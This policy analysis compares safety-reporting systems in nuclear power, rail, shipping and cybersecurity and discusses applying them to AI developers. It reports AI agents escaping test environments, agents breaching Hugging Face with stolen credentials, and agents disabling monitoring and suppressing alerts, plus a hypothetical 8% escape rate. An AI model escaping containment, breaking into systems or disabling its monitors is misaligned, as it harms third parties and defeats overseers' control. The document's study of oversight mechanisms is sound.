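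The operators also had a financial stake in each other's safety. The Price-Anderson Act caps liability for a nuclear accident, and if the damage exceeds one plant's insurance, all the other reactor operators have to contribute. Devanney, a harsh critic of the US nuclear regulator, argues that Three Mile Island made operators realize they were in effect insuring each other.

When one company's troubles can hurt a whole industry, its members also have a reason to hide things. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recounts how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer. As damaging information about both companies began to come out, other plant owners pressed them to settle. Fear of a public backlash led the industry to police itself, but it also led the industry to end a lawsuit that was revealing what had gone wrong.

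### How INPO works

About every two years, a team of 15 to 20 people evaluates each plant, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The team includes reactor operators and other specialists from different utilities. They watch crews handle simulated emergencies, examine maintenance and training, and compare the plant with standards that often go beyond the law. They rate the plant from 1 (excellent) to 5 (margin of safety substantially reduced). The chief executive hears the rating privately at the final meeting, and later teams check whether the company fixed the problems.

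In 2006 utilities lent INPO more than 600 people for short assignments, who took ideas back to their own plants. INPO costs far more to run than NASA's aviation reporting system, with a 2007 budget of $81.6 million compared with about $3 million a year.

INPO can't fine anyone or close a plant, so it relies on other forms of pressure:

- **Chief executives.** The ratings are secret from the public but have not always been secret from peers. Executives who attended INPO's annual meetings in its early years described its president showing each company's rating to the whole room. If a company ignores a serious problem, INPO's head can take it to the company's chief executive and then to its board.
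- **Insurance.** Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that the utilities own, sells policies only to INPO members and reads the evaluations. INPO can suspend a member that won't cooperate, which would make insurance hard to get. As of 2007 it had never needed to.
- **The regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can revoke a plant's license. INPO keeps its dealings with each company private, and a federal appeals court has let the NRC withhold INPO reports from the public. But INPO must make sure that the NRC learns of any defect the law requires the company to report. Trout, citing Rees, adds that INPO once brought about the firing of a plant owner's two top executives by leaking damaging information to the NRC.

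The last example suggests that peer pressure worked partly because someone outside the club could do worse.

INPO also pools operating experience. Between 1999 and 2003, main generator failures that hindered power production or prolonged a shutdown doubled across the industry. A plant that had one such failure might have treated it as bad luck. In 2004, INPO began visiting plants to examine their generators, and by 2007 it thought the trend had stabilized.

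In the early 1980s, by INPO's figures, the typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output and shut down automatically six times a year. By 2007 the median was above 91%, and most plants had no automatic shutdowns. The improvement can't all be credited to INPO, because every US operator was a member, which left no comparison group, and operators also made more money when their plants ran without interruption. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) offers another explanation, that plants became safer after the industry lost the favorable political and regulatory treatment it had enjoyed since the 1950s.

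### What the reviewers missed at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the reactor's high-pressure water.

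The corrosion had been under way for years, so INPO's teams, on their usual schedule, would have visited during that time. There were signs, including rust particles that kept clogging air monitor filters. The company had repeatedly put off properly cleaning and inspecting the lid. The NRC also missed the damage, and had let the plant run for several weeks past the date by which it originally wanted the nozzles inspected.

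Reviewers from the same industry may accept the same compromises as the people they review, and a peer who would have tolerated the rust is unlikely to report it as a problem. Reason's substitution test has the same weakness.

INPO was much better at spreading the lesson than at finding the hole. It issued a report on the shortfalls in safety culture behind the event. It also told every plant to discuss the case with its managers and to investigate abnormal conditions that nobody could readily explain. Its teams then checked what each plant had done.

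### WANO and the limits that Fukushima exposed

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster also had a precursor. In 1975 a reactor of the same type near Leningrad had a serious accident, which Soviet authorities kept secret even from operators at similar plants. In May 1989 nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) to share such experience across borders. According to INPO's *Member services*, WANO includes every company and country with an operating commercial nuclear plant and is not a regulator. It organizes peer reviews much like INPO's, but its members have no common insurer or regulator to back it.

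Tokyo Electric Power, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, was a WANO member at the time of the March 2011 accident. A tsunami more than twice as high as the plant's defenses could handle disabled the backup power, and three reactor cores melted. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how well people ran a plant, so a team could have found the crews competent without checking whether the site could survive a wave of that size. Afterwards, WANO's members agreed to more frequent reviews that would also cover emergency preparedness, severe accidents and some aspects of design.

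Sharing a lesson also doesn't ensure that anyone will pay to apply it. After Three Mile Island, European regulators began to require filters that trap radioactive material when operators vent gas from an overpressurized reactor building. US and Japanese regulators did not, and the US industry thought the filters were too expensive, according to Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation*. Unfiltered gas from three Fukushima reactors contaminated land and forced about 100,000 people to relocate for the long term. NRC staff later estimated that the filters would cost $15 million to $20 million per reactor.

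### Confidential channels for rail workers and seafarers

INPO and WANO's reviews of companies depend on workers being willing to tell reviewers what is wrong. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* describes a safety survey on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig a few weeks before it exploded in 2010. The survey team found the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. Yet 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

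Rail and shipping have confidential systems that let workers go around their employers.

| System | Who runs it | Who may report | Protection | How lessons return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3RS (US rail) | The Federal Railroad Administration sponsors it and NASA receives the reports | Employees of railroads that have joined | Confidentiality, and no discipline from the railroad or the regulator for close calls that qualify | A team from the railroad, its unions and the regulator recommends changes |
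| CIRAS (British rail and other transport) | A subsidiary of the Rail Safety and Standards Board, an industry body | Staff and contractors of member companies | Confidentiality | The company replies through CIRAS, which also publishes selected cases |
| CHIRP Maritime (shipping) | An independent British charity | Seafarers and others in the industry, worldwide | Confidentiality | CHIRP raises the problem with the company if the reporter agrees, and publishes cases with expert comments |

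NASA handles C3RS reports as it does aviation reports, and a committee like those at the airlines reviews them. The program's protection against employer discipline goes further than the FAA's waiver, but applies only where the railroad, its unions and the regulator have signed an agreement. Most large freight railroads stayed out for years, but two began trials with some of their workers in 2024. Studies of the early sites found that safety improved.

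CIRAS began in Scotland in 1996, and the government extended it to the whole British main line after the Ladbroke Grove crash killed 31 people in 1999. It offers no immunity, but many reports don't require it because they concern working conditions rather than the reporter's own mistakes. A track worker who thinks the night shifts are dangerously long mainly needs to keep a manager from learning who complained, while a driver who has just passed a red signal also needs protection from punishment.

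CHIRP has taken maritime reports since 2003. A ship may be owned in one country, registered in another and crewed from several more, so no single authority could promise immunity to everyone aboard. A reporter can also be easy to identify in a crew of 20. CHIRP therefore asks for the reporter's consent before contacting the company, and sometimes has to choose between protecting the reporter and getting a problem on a particular ship fixed.

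### The argument over an INPO for AI

In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj applies Rees's idea to the largest AI companies and offers nuclear self-regulation as a blueprint. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines.

Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, adds that even well-intentioned developers would need an AI equivalent of INPO. Suppose six developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. Sharing evidence before release could lower that chance. Trout proposes that the government require developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a mutual insurer that they jointly own and that inspects them. That would tie membership to insurance,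 as in nuclear power, and could protect the companies from antitrust claims over sharing safety practices.

The comparison depends on whether AI developers share the conditions that helped INPO work. Frontier developers do share a reputation to some extent. The British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that recent incidents, including agents breaking out of test environments, had damaged trust in AI. But an incident can hurt one developer more than its rivals. Sam Altman said that the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Its rivals had no obligation to pause and could have used the time to catch up. Unlike reactor operators, AI developers also don't have to pay for each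 other's accidents.

The number of companies is more encouraging. INPO has 22 members, and only six AI developers signed a voluntary White House safety commitment in September 2026 (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A small American group would leave out Chinese developers, though WANO brought in operators from both sides of the Cold War. Even INPO has had trouble with newcomers, as several nuclear startups were reluctant to join (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to do so in July 2026 (Nuclear News, 2026, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*).

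The technology condition is harder for AI to meet. A reactor runs for decades, so advice about its generator stays useful, but an AI developer may replace a model within months. An AI version of INPO would do better to start with practices that outlast any one model, such as isolating test environments from the internet. The escapes of 2026 are the kind of repeated failure that peer inspectors could look for.

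Those inspectors would often work for a competitor. In 1979 most American utilities sold electricity in separate territories and lost nothing by showing a neighbor how they maintained their pumps. An engineer from Google who inspected OpenAI's systems might learn things worth a lot of money. INPO says utilities kept sharing after deregulation made some of them competitors, so competition doesn't necessarily prevent sharing. But the utilities mostly shared information about running plants safely, while the details of a dangerous AI capability may also reveal how to build a better product. Permanent staff or outside auditors could do the most sensitive inspections, but those inspections would lose some of the expertise that makes peer review useful.

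Finally, there has to be a credible threat from outside. In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Washington had intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that by December Congress had three serious bills that would create a regulator able to block dangerous models, and that a White House task force had given developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. This pressure is real, but it is less certain than the NRC's continuing oversight of nuclear operators, because an AI company can hope that a bill will fail or an administration will change its mind.

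Critics doubt that the AI industry should police itself at all. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler stresses that AI companies need to make decisions in the public interest. Axios reports a worry that the largest companies could write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. INPO's secrecy would also be a drawback, because customers and the public would not know which developer had received the worst rating. After Deepwater Horizon, the Oil Spill Commission heard INPO's leaders describe their model, but still concluded that the offshore oil industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight.

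OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are nevertheless working to create a standards body of their own. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported OpenAI's confirmation of the project in September. The companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that the body would be modeled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms, and would set standards for reporting incidents. But a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight too, until a draft executive order stalled, and they have not said what enforcement powers their body would have. INPO could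 take a stubborn member's case to people who controlled that member's insurance and license, whereas an AI developer could leave the new body unless the founders or Congress gave it similar power over its members.

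## Cybersecurity: vulnerability disclosure and information-sharing organizations

Outsiders can look for faults in software they have bought or downloaded, which they can't do in a nuclear plant. The software industry handles their findings through coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which someone who finds a security flaw tells the product's maker privately, then publishes the flaw after allowing time for a fix.

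Attackers often try the same trick on one bank after another, so companies that use the software warn others in their sector through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), which collect and pass on news of attacks.

### From a private report to a public flaw

In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use to find each other. An attacker could have used the flaw to send a bank's customers to a fake website. It was in the system's design, so many companies' products had it.

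1. Kaminsky told a few experts privately, and 16 people met at Microsoft in March to plan a fix.
2. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University helped bring in other makers. A coordinator like this is most useful when a flaw affects many companies or when a maker ignores the person who found it. CERT/CC passes on that person's name unless they ask it not to, so a report can be confidential.
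3. The flaw got an identifier, CVE-2008-1447, in a public catalogue that MITRE runs. Makers and customers could then be sure they were discussing the same flaw.
4. The makers agreed to release their fixes on July 8. Without such an agreement, the finder or coordinator usually sets a deadline. CERT/CC's default is 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90.
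5. The makers released their patches together. If one had gone early, attackers could have studied its patch and gone after the other makers' customers.
6. Kaminsky planned to publish the details a month later, so that network operators had time to install the patches. Another researcher guessed them, a security company accidentally confirmed the guess, and they were public after 13 days.

### Deadlines and promises not to sue

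Without a deadline, a maker can ignore a private report indefinitely. Some researchers used to respond by publishing flaws immediately, which put pressure on makers but also showed attackers what to exploit. A deadline keeps the pressure on the maker but gives it time to fix the flaw.

There is reasonable evidence that pressure from disclosure leads software vendors to fix flaws faster. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) estimated that once a flaw was public, its vendor became nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Google's Project Zero reported that vendors took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it found in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. That decline has no comparison group, and vendors can ignore an unknown researcher's report more easily than one from Google.

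The threat of publication gives security researchers leverage that NASA's aviation reporting system lacks, because its alerts come with no deadline.

Researchers also had to worry about lawsuits. In a 2016 survey by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, 60% of researchers said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a maker. Many organizations now promise not to sue people who follow published rules, such as not copying customers' data. The Pentagon adopted such a policy in 2016.

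An organization's promise not to sue outside security researchers binds only that organization, just as the FAA's waiver binds only the FAA. But pilots need protection for their own mistakes, while security researchers report other people's mistakes and need protection for the testing that uncovered them. The promise therefore does not protect an employee who reports a failure inside the company.

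AI is straining these timetables. Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that attackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. It cites a March estimate by the security firm Mandiant that patches arrived an average of seven days after the attacks they were meant to stop. A 90-day wait also makes less sense if other people with the same AI tools are likely to find the flaw in the meantime.

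### How an ISAC works

The financial sector's information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) opened in 1999 and has thousands of member firms, which pay for access. Suppose employees at a member bank receive emails that link to a fake login page. The bank sends the page's address to the ISAC, which can remove the bank's name before passing on the warning. Other banks can then block the page before their own employees see it.

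Each warning usually carries a label from the Traffic Light Protocol, which tells recipients how far they may pass it on:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the individuals who received it directly |
| Amber+Strict | People in the recipient's organization who need it |
| Amber | People in the recipient's organization, and its clients, who need it |
| Green | The recipient's wider professional community |
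| Clear | Anyone |

A bank might put a green label on the fake page's address and a red label on an account of how the attackers got in. The labels are a convention without legal force, so they work only if members trust one another to follow them.

Members can also read every warning without contributing any. Automated Indicator Sharing is a US government program that exchanges technical warnings with companies and ISACs. *Only 6 Non-Federal Groups Share Cyber Threat Info with Homeland Security* (Marks, 2018) reported that about 190 organizations outside the federal government received the program's warnings, but only six sent any. The count understates participation if any of the six passed on reports from their own members, as an ISAC would. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general later found that the volume of shared warnings fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, which officials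 blamed largely on one federal agency that had stopped contributing.

A large membership doesn't guarantee much new information either. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied a volunteer group of more than 4,000 people who shared information about threats related to COVID-19. Most of the group's list came from existing industry sources, but the volunteers added more that was new on COVID-19 itself. Existing detection services already covered about 58% of the web domains on the whole list, but only 25% of those related to COVID-19.

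These figures don't measure whether members suffered fewer successful attacks. Most members only read reports, but that can be fine, since a small credit union with no security staff may have little to report and still benefit from blocking a fake page. The greater problem is that a bank that sees an attack gains little by reporting it, because it gets everyone else's warnings whether or not it reports. Pilots have more reason to report, since reporting to NASA may at least spare them a suspension.

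### When the flaw is in an AI model

In 2023 researchers found that they could make ChatGPT output text from its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, after the 90-day wait customary in software security. OpenAI could block the particular request they had used, but the researchers warned that this would not fix the underlying problem, because the model would still have memorized the text.

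Many AI flaws have no clear patch in this sense. Engineers can often correct a faulty line of ordinary code and confirm that the fault is gone. With a model, they may add a filter or train it further, then find that a reworded request gets the same result. A deadline can force the developer to respond, but nobody may be able to say on day 90 whether the flaw is fixed. Distributing changes is easier for a company that runs its own model, because it can change the model for every user at once without waiting for customers to install anything. It can't do this for models that people have downloaded.

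A request that defeats one company's safeguards will often work against another's. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that reporting such a flaw to a dozen organizations could take a day or more of filling in forms. Kaminsky's flaw was just as widespread, but the makers of the affected software could agree on a common fix. AI developers train their models separately, so one may have a fix in a week while another has none. Publishing the flaw would then expose the slower company's users.

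The problem extends to products built on the models. *The Invisible Backbone* (2026), from the American advocacy group ARI, points out that other industries depend on models from just a few providers, so a weakness in one can spread widely. A developer that learns of a flaw may therefore need to warn hospitals and banks as well as other developers.

People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Software that lets a stranger read a patient's records is clearly flawed. But suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot encourages a user's delusions in 1 of every 50 test conversations. The developer might reply that the conversations were unrealistic, that the rate is lower than its rivals', or that a more cautious model would refuse to help people who need it. CERT/CC can't settle this dispute by reproducing the behavior, because both sides may agree on the result and still disagree about whether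 it is acceptable.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed adapting software vulnerability disclosure to AI. Researchers would use a standard report form and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not only security flaws, and promise not to take legal action against people who followed the rules. A shared system would send each report to everyone the flaw might affect.

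Some of the same researchers built a version of that system the following year. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems, then gathered feedback from 49 experts at 32 organizations. They found that people often didn't know where to report a flaw, and that the organizations receiving reports rarely passed them on.

FLARE-AI accepts reports of both vulnerabilities and incidents, without asking people to decide which they have found. The answers to a few opening questions determine which questions come next. Six fields are compulsory, and a person can fill in up to 30 if they are relevant. The tool produces a machine-readable report and suggests which developers, coordinators and incident databases should get it. If the case involves child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, the tool directs the person to the authorities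 and doesn't accept the material.

When the tool launched in July 2026, it was still a demonstration. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it could deliver reports to only a few organizations that had agreed to receive them. People had to download the report and send it to the others themselves. Delivering reports to every organization would remove most of the repeated form-filling, but someone would still have to establish who was affected and agree on when to publish, as CERT/CC and the makers did in 2008. Accepting every kind of flaw also shifts the decision about what counts from the person reporting to the developer, who may have reasons to reject a report.

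### The AI-ISAC and the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

The US government has announced an AI version of each model. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, through which AI companies could share information about threats with each other and with the government. Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026 that the AI-ISAC would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. Nick Andersen, an official at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, said that agencies were circulating a draft memo on how to create it and that there was no timeline.

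The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since. In August, ARI still said the AI sector lacked mechanisms for sharing information. CISA's position has weakened too. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, reported in November that the White House had left CISA off its new AI task force.

Some purposes may not require a new body. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, suggested using existing ISACs for AI security. That would suit a bank that wants to warn other banks about an attack on its customer service chatbot, but it would suit frontier developers less well because they have no sector ISAC. There are also so few of them that removing a company's name from a report might not hide its identity. A warning about an agent that submitted visa applications to the State Department, for example, would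 probably identify its developer to everyone in the group.

The clearinghouse is further along. President Trump ordered it on June 2, 2026, and the White House (2026) announced its launch in July under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to receive and prioritize flaws. The Treasury Department leads it, with help from CISA and the Pentagon, and participation is voluntary. Gold Eagle responds to the large number of flaws that AI companies' models are finding in other companies' software. It checks the reports, removes duplicates and feeds them into VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosures.

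In July, the government announced Gold Eagle as a broader coordination system, but a CISA fact sheet in August presented it as a sorting layer for VINCE, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

Experts interviewed by Cybersecurity Dive thought even the smaller version could struggle. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, saw value in checking reports before they reach overworked volunteer programmers. But she said CERT/CC lacked the analysts for a program this size, and that a central store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Dan Lorenc, who runs a software security company, expected most people to keep reporting flaws to the software's maker first. IBM and the Linux Foundation are among those that have started their own coordination projects, and a group including NVIDIA has proposed another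 exchange, called SAFE, according to Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*.

The government has also left open some of the terms that make ordinary disclosure work. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) lists several unanswered questions, including how long participants may keep a flaw to themselves and whether makers must commit to patching it. If no deadline applies, Gold Eagle could collect flaws faster than anyone fixes them. Companies also have reasons for caution. In Pape's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (2026), a lawyer warns that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting flaws. The 2015 law that protects some of this sharing is due to lapse on December 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting*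 (2026).

### A flaw in software is not a company's failure

Gold Eagle was not meant to collect reports of AI companies' own failures. The law firm alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) stresses that telling Gold Eagle about a flaw is separate from reporting an active security incident, and that incident reports should go through existing channels. At its November 12 meeting, the White House task force discussed standards for how AI developers report safety incidents, but EconoTimes does not mention a decision.

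A company that reports a flaw in someone else's software risks little embarrassment and may win praise, but one that reports its own failure has to explain what its staff knew and why they went ahead. A software maker can also patch a flaw without knowing who found it, while correcting a company's testing practices requires knowing something about how that company works.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test through an unknown flaw in the software meant to contain it. The developer could report the flaw, and the software's maker could patch it for everyone, without anyone outside the developer learning of the escape. The engineer who left an internet connection open to meet a Friday deadline would have had no flaw to report, because the software worked as designed. Other developers needed to know that managers had accepted the same shortcut before two earlier releases, and only someone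 inside the company could have told them.

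## Legal protections for reporters and reports

An engineer who reports a shortcut to an outside body could lose their job, and the employer could lose a lawsuit as a result. American law mostly addresses these risks separately.

| Threat | A law or policy against it | Whom it protects | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty from a regulator | The FAA's waiver for people who report to NASA | The person who filed | Deliberate violations, accidents and crimes |
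| Use in a lawsuit | Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Hospitals, their staff and the organizations that analyze their reports | Medical records and anything kept for another purpose |
| Release under public records law | A 1996 law on safety information given to the FAA | Airlines and others who volunteer information | The airline's own copies, if a court orders it to produce them |
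| Antitrust claims | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | Companies that exchange warnings about attacks | Price-fixing, and exchanges about other kinds of failure |
| Retaliation by an employer | Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Hospital staff who report in good faith | Discipline for the error itself |

### The hospital privilege and its limits

A hospital that works with a patient safety organization under the 2005 Act sets up an internal process for gathering information to send to the organization. Accounts that staff write for this process, such as a nurse's description of a mix-up, become "patient safety work product". A patient's lawyer can't obtain them, and a licensing board can't use them to discipline the nurse. Prosecutors can use them only if a judge reads them in private and finds evidence of a crime that is material to the case and not reasonably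 available elsewhere.

The privilege does not cover medical records, bills or other original records, or information that exists separately from the reporting process, even if a provider sends a copy to a patient safety organization. It also would not have kept out the recording that prosecutors played at RaDonda Vaught's trial, because she was talking to law enforcement rather than reporting to a safety organization.

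Courts have disagreed about whether the privilege covers documents that serve two purposes. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the family of a woman who died after spine surgery wanted an incident report that a nurse had entered in the hospital's safety system. Kentucky's Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover information the state required hospitals to record. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the court clarified that a hospital that had met its state obligations could keep the rest of its safety system private.

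In 2004, Florida voters gave patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents. The state's Supreme Court ruled in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017) that the federal Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act did not override that right. But in *In re BayCare Medical Group* (2024), the federal appeals court covering Florida held that a document can be privileged even if the hospital also uses it for other purposes. So when a nurse files a report, a Florida hospital can't be sure who will eventually read it.

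AI developers would face the same problem if Congress gave them a similar privilege. The more a state required them to record and report, the less the privilege would cover.

### Airline data after a crash

The 1996 law stops the FAA from releasing voluntarily submitted safety information if the agency finds that release would discourage such reports and that the information helps it do its job. A 2012 law added specific limits on what the FAA may release from the airline reporting programs and flight data described earlier. Neither law expressly stops a court from ordering an airline to hand over its own copies.

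Federal courts disagreed after two crashes about whether pilots' reports to their airlines are privileged. An American Airlines jet hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, and a federal judge in Florida later gave the airline's pilot reports a limited privilege, partly because disclosure would discourage pilots from filing them. In 2006, a Comair jet crashed after taking off from the wrong runway in Lexington, Kentucky, killing 49 people. A federal court there refused to recognize a privilege and ordered Comair to produce its reports. The court reasoned that Congress had already legislated on the confidentiality of this information and had not created a privilege.

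Pilots at both airlines had filed reports under programs that promised confidentiality. Whether that promise protected the reports depended on which court heard the lawsuit.

### *Critical Mass* and public records

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency, so a company's candid account of its failures could become public if the company sends it to the government. In 1984 the Critical Mass Energy Project, a group critical of nuclear power, requested reports on plant safety events from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. INPO had given the commission these reports on the understanding that it would not publish them.

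The case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC*, concerned an exemption for confidential commercial information. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled, by seven votes to four, that commercial information given voluntarily is confidential if the company would not customarily make it public. INPO did not make its reports public, so the commission could withhold them. For information that the government had compelled companies to provide, the court kept an older, stricter test, under which the information is confidential only if its release would cause competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information.

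The group objected that an agency and an industry could agree to call reports voluntary in order to keep them secret, even when the agency had the power to demand them. The court answered that the law does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. That may be a correct reading of the statute, but it largely fails to resolve the group's practical concern. An AI agency that relied on voluntary reports could learn much that the public would never see.

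In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the competitive harm requirement. Companies can now also claim the exemption for much of the information they are required to report, at least if they keep it private and the government has assured them that it will do the same. The exemption applies only to requests made to federal agencies, so a plaintiff can still demand the same document from the company.

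### Cybersecurity's broader shield, which may lapse

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces several legal risks for companies that share warnings about cyberattacks. A company that follows the Act's rules, which include removing irrelevant personal information, can't be sued for sharing a warning. Exchanging warnings with competitors doesn't violate antitrust law, agencies can't release the warnings under public records laws, and regulators generally can't use them to take action against the company's lawful activities. Giving the government a warning also doesn't waive the company's legal privileges.

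This protection covers technical information about threats, such as a malicious web address or a way around a security control. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face in July 2026. The protection would probably cover a description of that flaw, but probably not an account of how OpenAI's staff set up the test and which warnings they missed.

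A stopgap measure keeps the law in force until December 11, 2026. Congress has already let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) reports that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035. Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal without a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Information shared before a lapse stays protected, but companies don't yet know whether the law will cover warnings they send after December 11.

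A separate 2022 law protects incident reports that companies send to the federal agency CISA. Both mandatory and voluntary reports are exempt from federal, state and local public records laws, according to GovInfo's *Title 6—Domestic Security*. The reports and any documents created solely to prepare them also can't be used in court, though other documents remain available to plaintiffs.

Antitrust law is a particular concern for frontier developers because there are so few of them. If several agreed to delay a dangerous model, a rival or customer might call it a conspiracy to limit competition. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Latta, 2026), proposed in June, would exempt companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about serious AI security risks, including the risk that people lose the ability to monitor or contain a system. Companies could also coordinate a delay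 if they first notified the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. A company that is sued would have to prove that it acted in good faith and exclusively for security. The proposal would not protect the company from other lawsuits, nor would it protect the engineer who found the problem.

Retaliation gets less attention in these laws. The 2005 Act forbids hospitals from firing, demoting or otherwise penalizing staff for reporting in good faith, but the cybersecurity laws mostly protect organizations. An AI engineer would have to rely largely on whistleblower law, which tends to cover reports of illegal conduct or serious danger better than reports of ordinary mistakes.

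### The report is protected, but the facts are not

Most laws that keep reports out of court may protect a document someone created to report an event, but not the event itself or records that would have existed anyway.

In a hypothetical case, an engineer leaves a test connected to the internet to meet a Friday deadline, and the AI agent being tested breaks into another company's server. That company sues the developer, and its lawyers request all the developer's records of the incident. AI developers have no equivalent of the hospital privilege, but this example assumes that Congress has given them one.

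| What the lawyers want | Can they get it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's original logs | Yes | The company keeps them for every test |
| Messages in which a manager approved the open connection | Yes | They date from before the incident |
| The engineer's report to the receiving body | No | The engineer wrote it for that body |
| The company's analysis of why the shortcut became routine | No | The company prepared it for that body |
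| The logs attached to the analysis | Yes, from the company's own files | Attaching a record to a report does not protect the original |
| Records that state law requires | Probably | The company had to keep them whether or not it reported voluntarily |

The lawyers could also question the engineer under oath. The engineer would have to say who approved the connection, but not what the report said about it.

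The case is harder if the company then repeats the test 500 times and the agent leaves the test environment in 40 of them. The privilege would cover this result because the company produced it for its report, even though an escape rate of 8% may be the best evidence that the break-in was foreseeable. The plaintiff could ask the court to order new runs, but only if the company had kept the same version of the model and a working copy of the test would they be possible. Hospitals already have to keep patients' charts. A privilege for AI developers should therefore come with a duty to keep logs and model versions, so that the facts plaintiffs have a right to are still available.

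Without a special privilege, a company can have its lawyers direct the investigation and then claim attorney-client privilege or the protection for work prepared for litigation, but these claims sometimes fail. After hackers stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, a federal court ordered the bank to give plaintiffs a security firm's report because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Relying on lawyers also discourages companies from sharing what they learn, since a company that shows its analysis to other developers will often lose attorney-client privilege. The lawyers' safest advice is to keep the lesson inside the company, where United's warning stayed in 1974.

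### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face. GovAI noted that state officials had said the incident fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting, but the state could still sue under other laws. California alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026).

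The complaint draws on OpenAI's own disclosures. Boone reports that Bonta cited the company's October announcement that agents inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Bonta also cited a research report, published a month later, that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers could use both findings, but their lawyers can now see how a prosecutor might cite them in a complaint.

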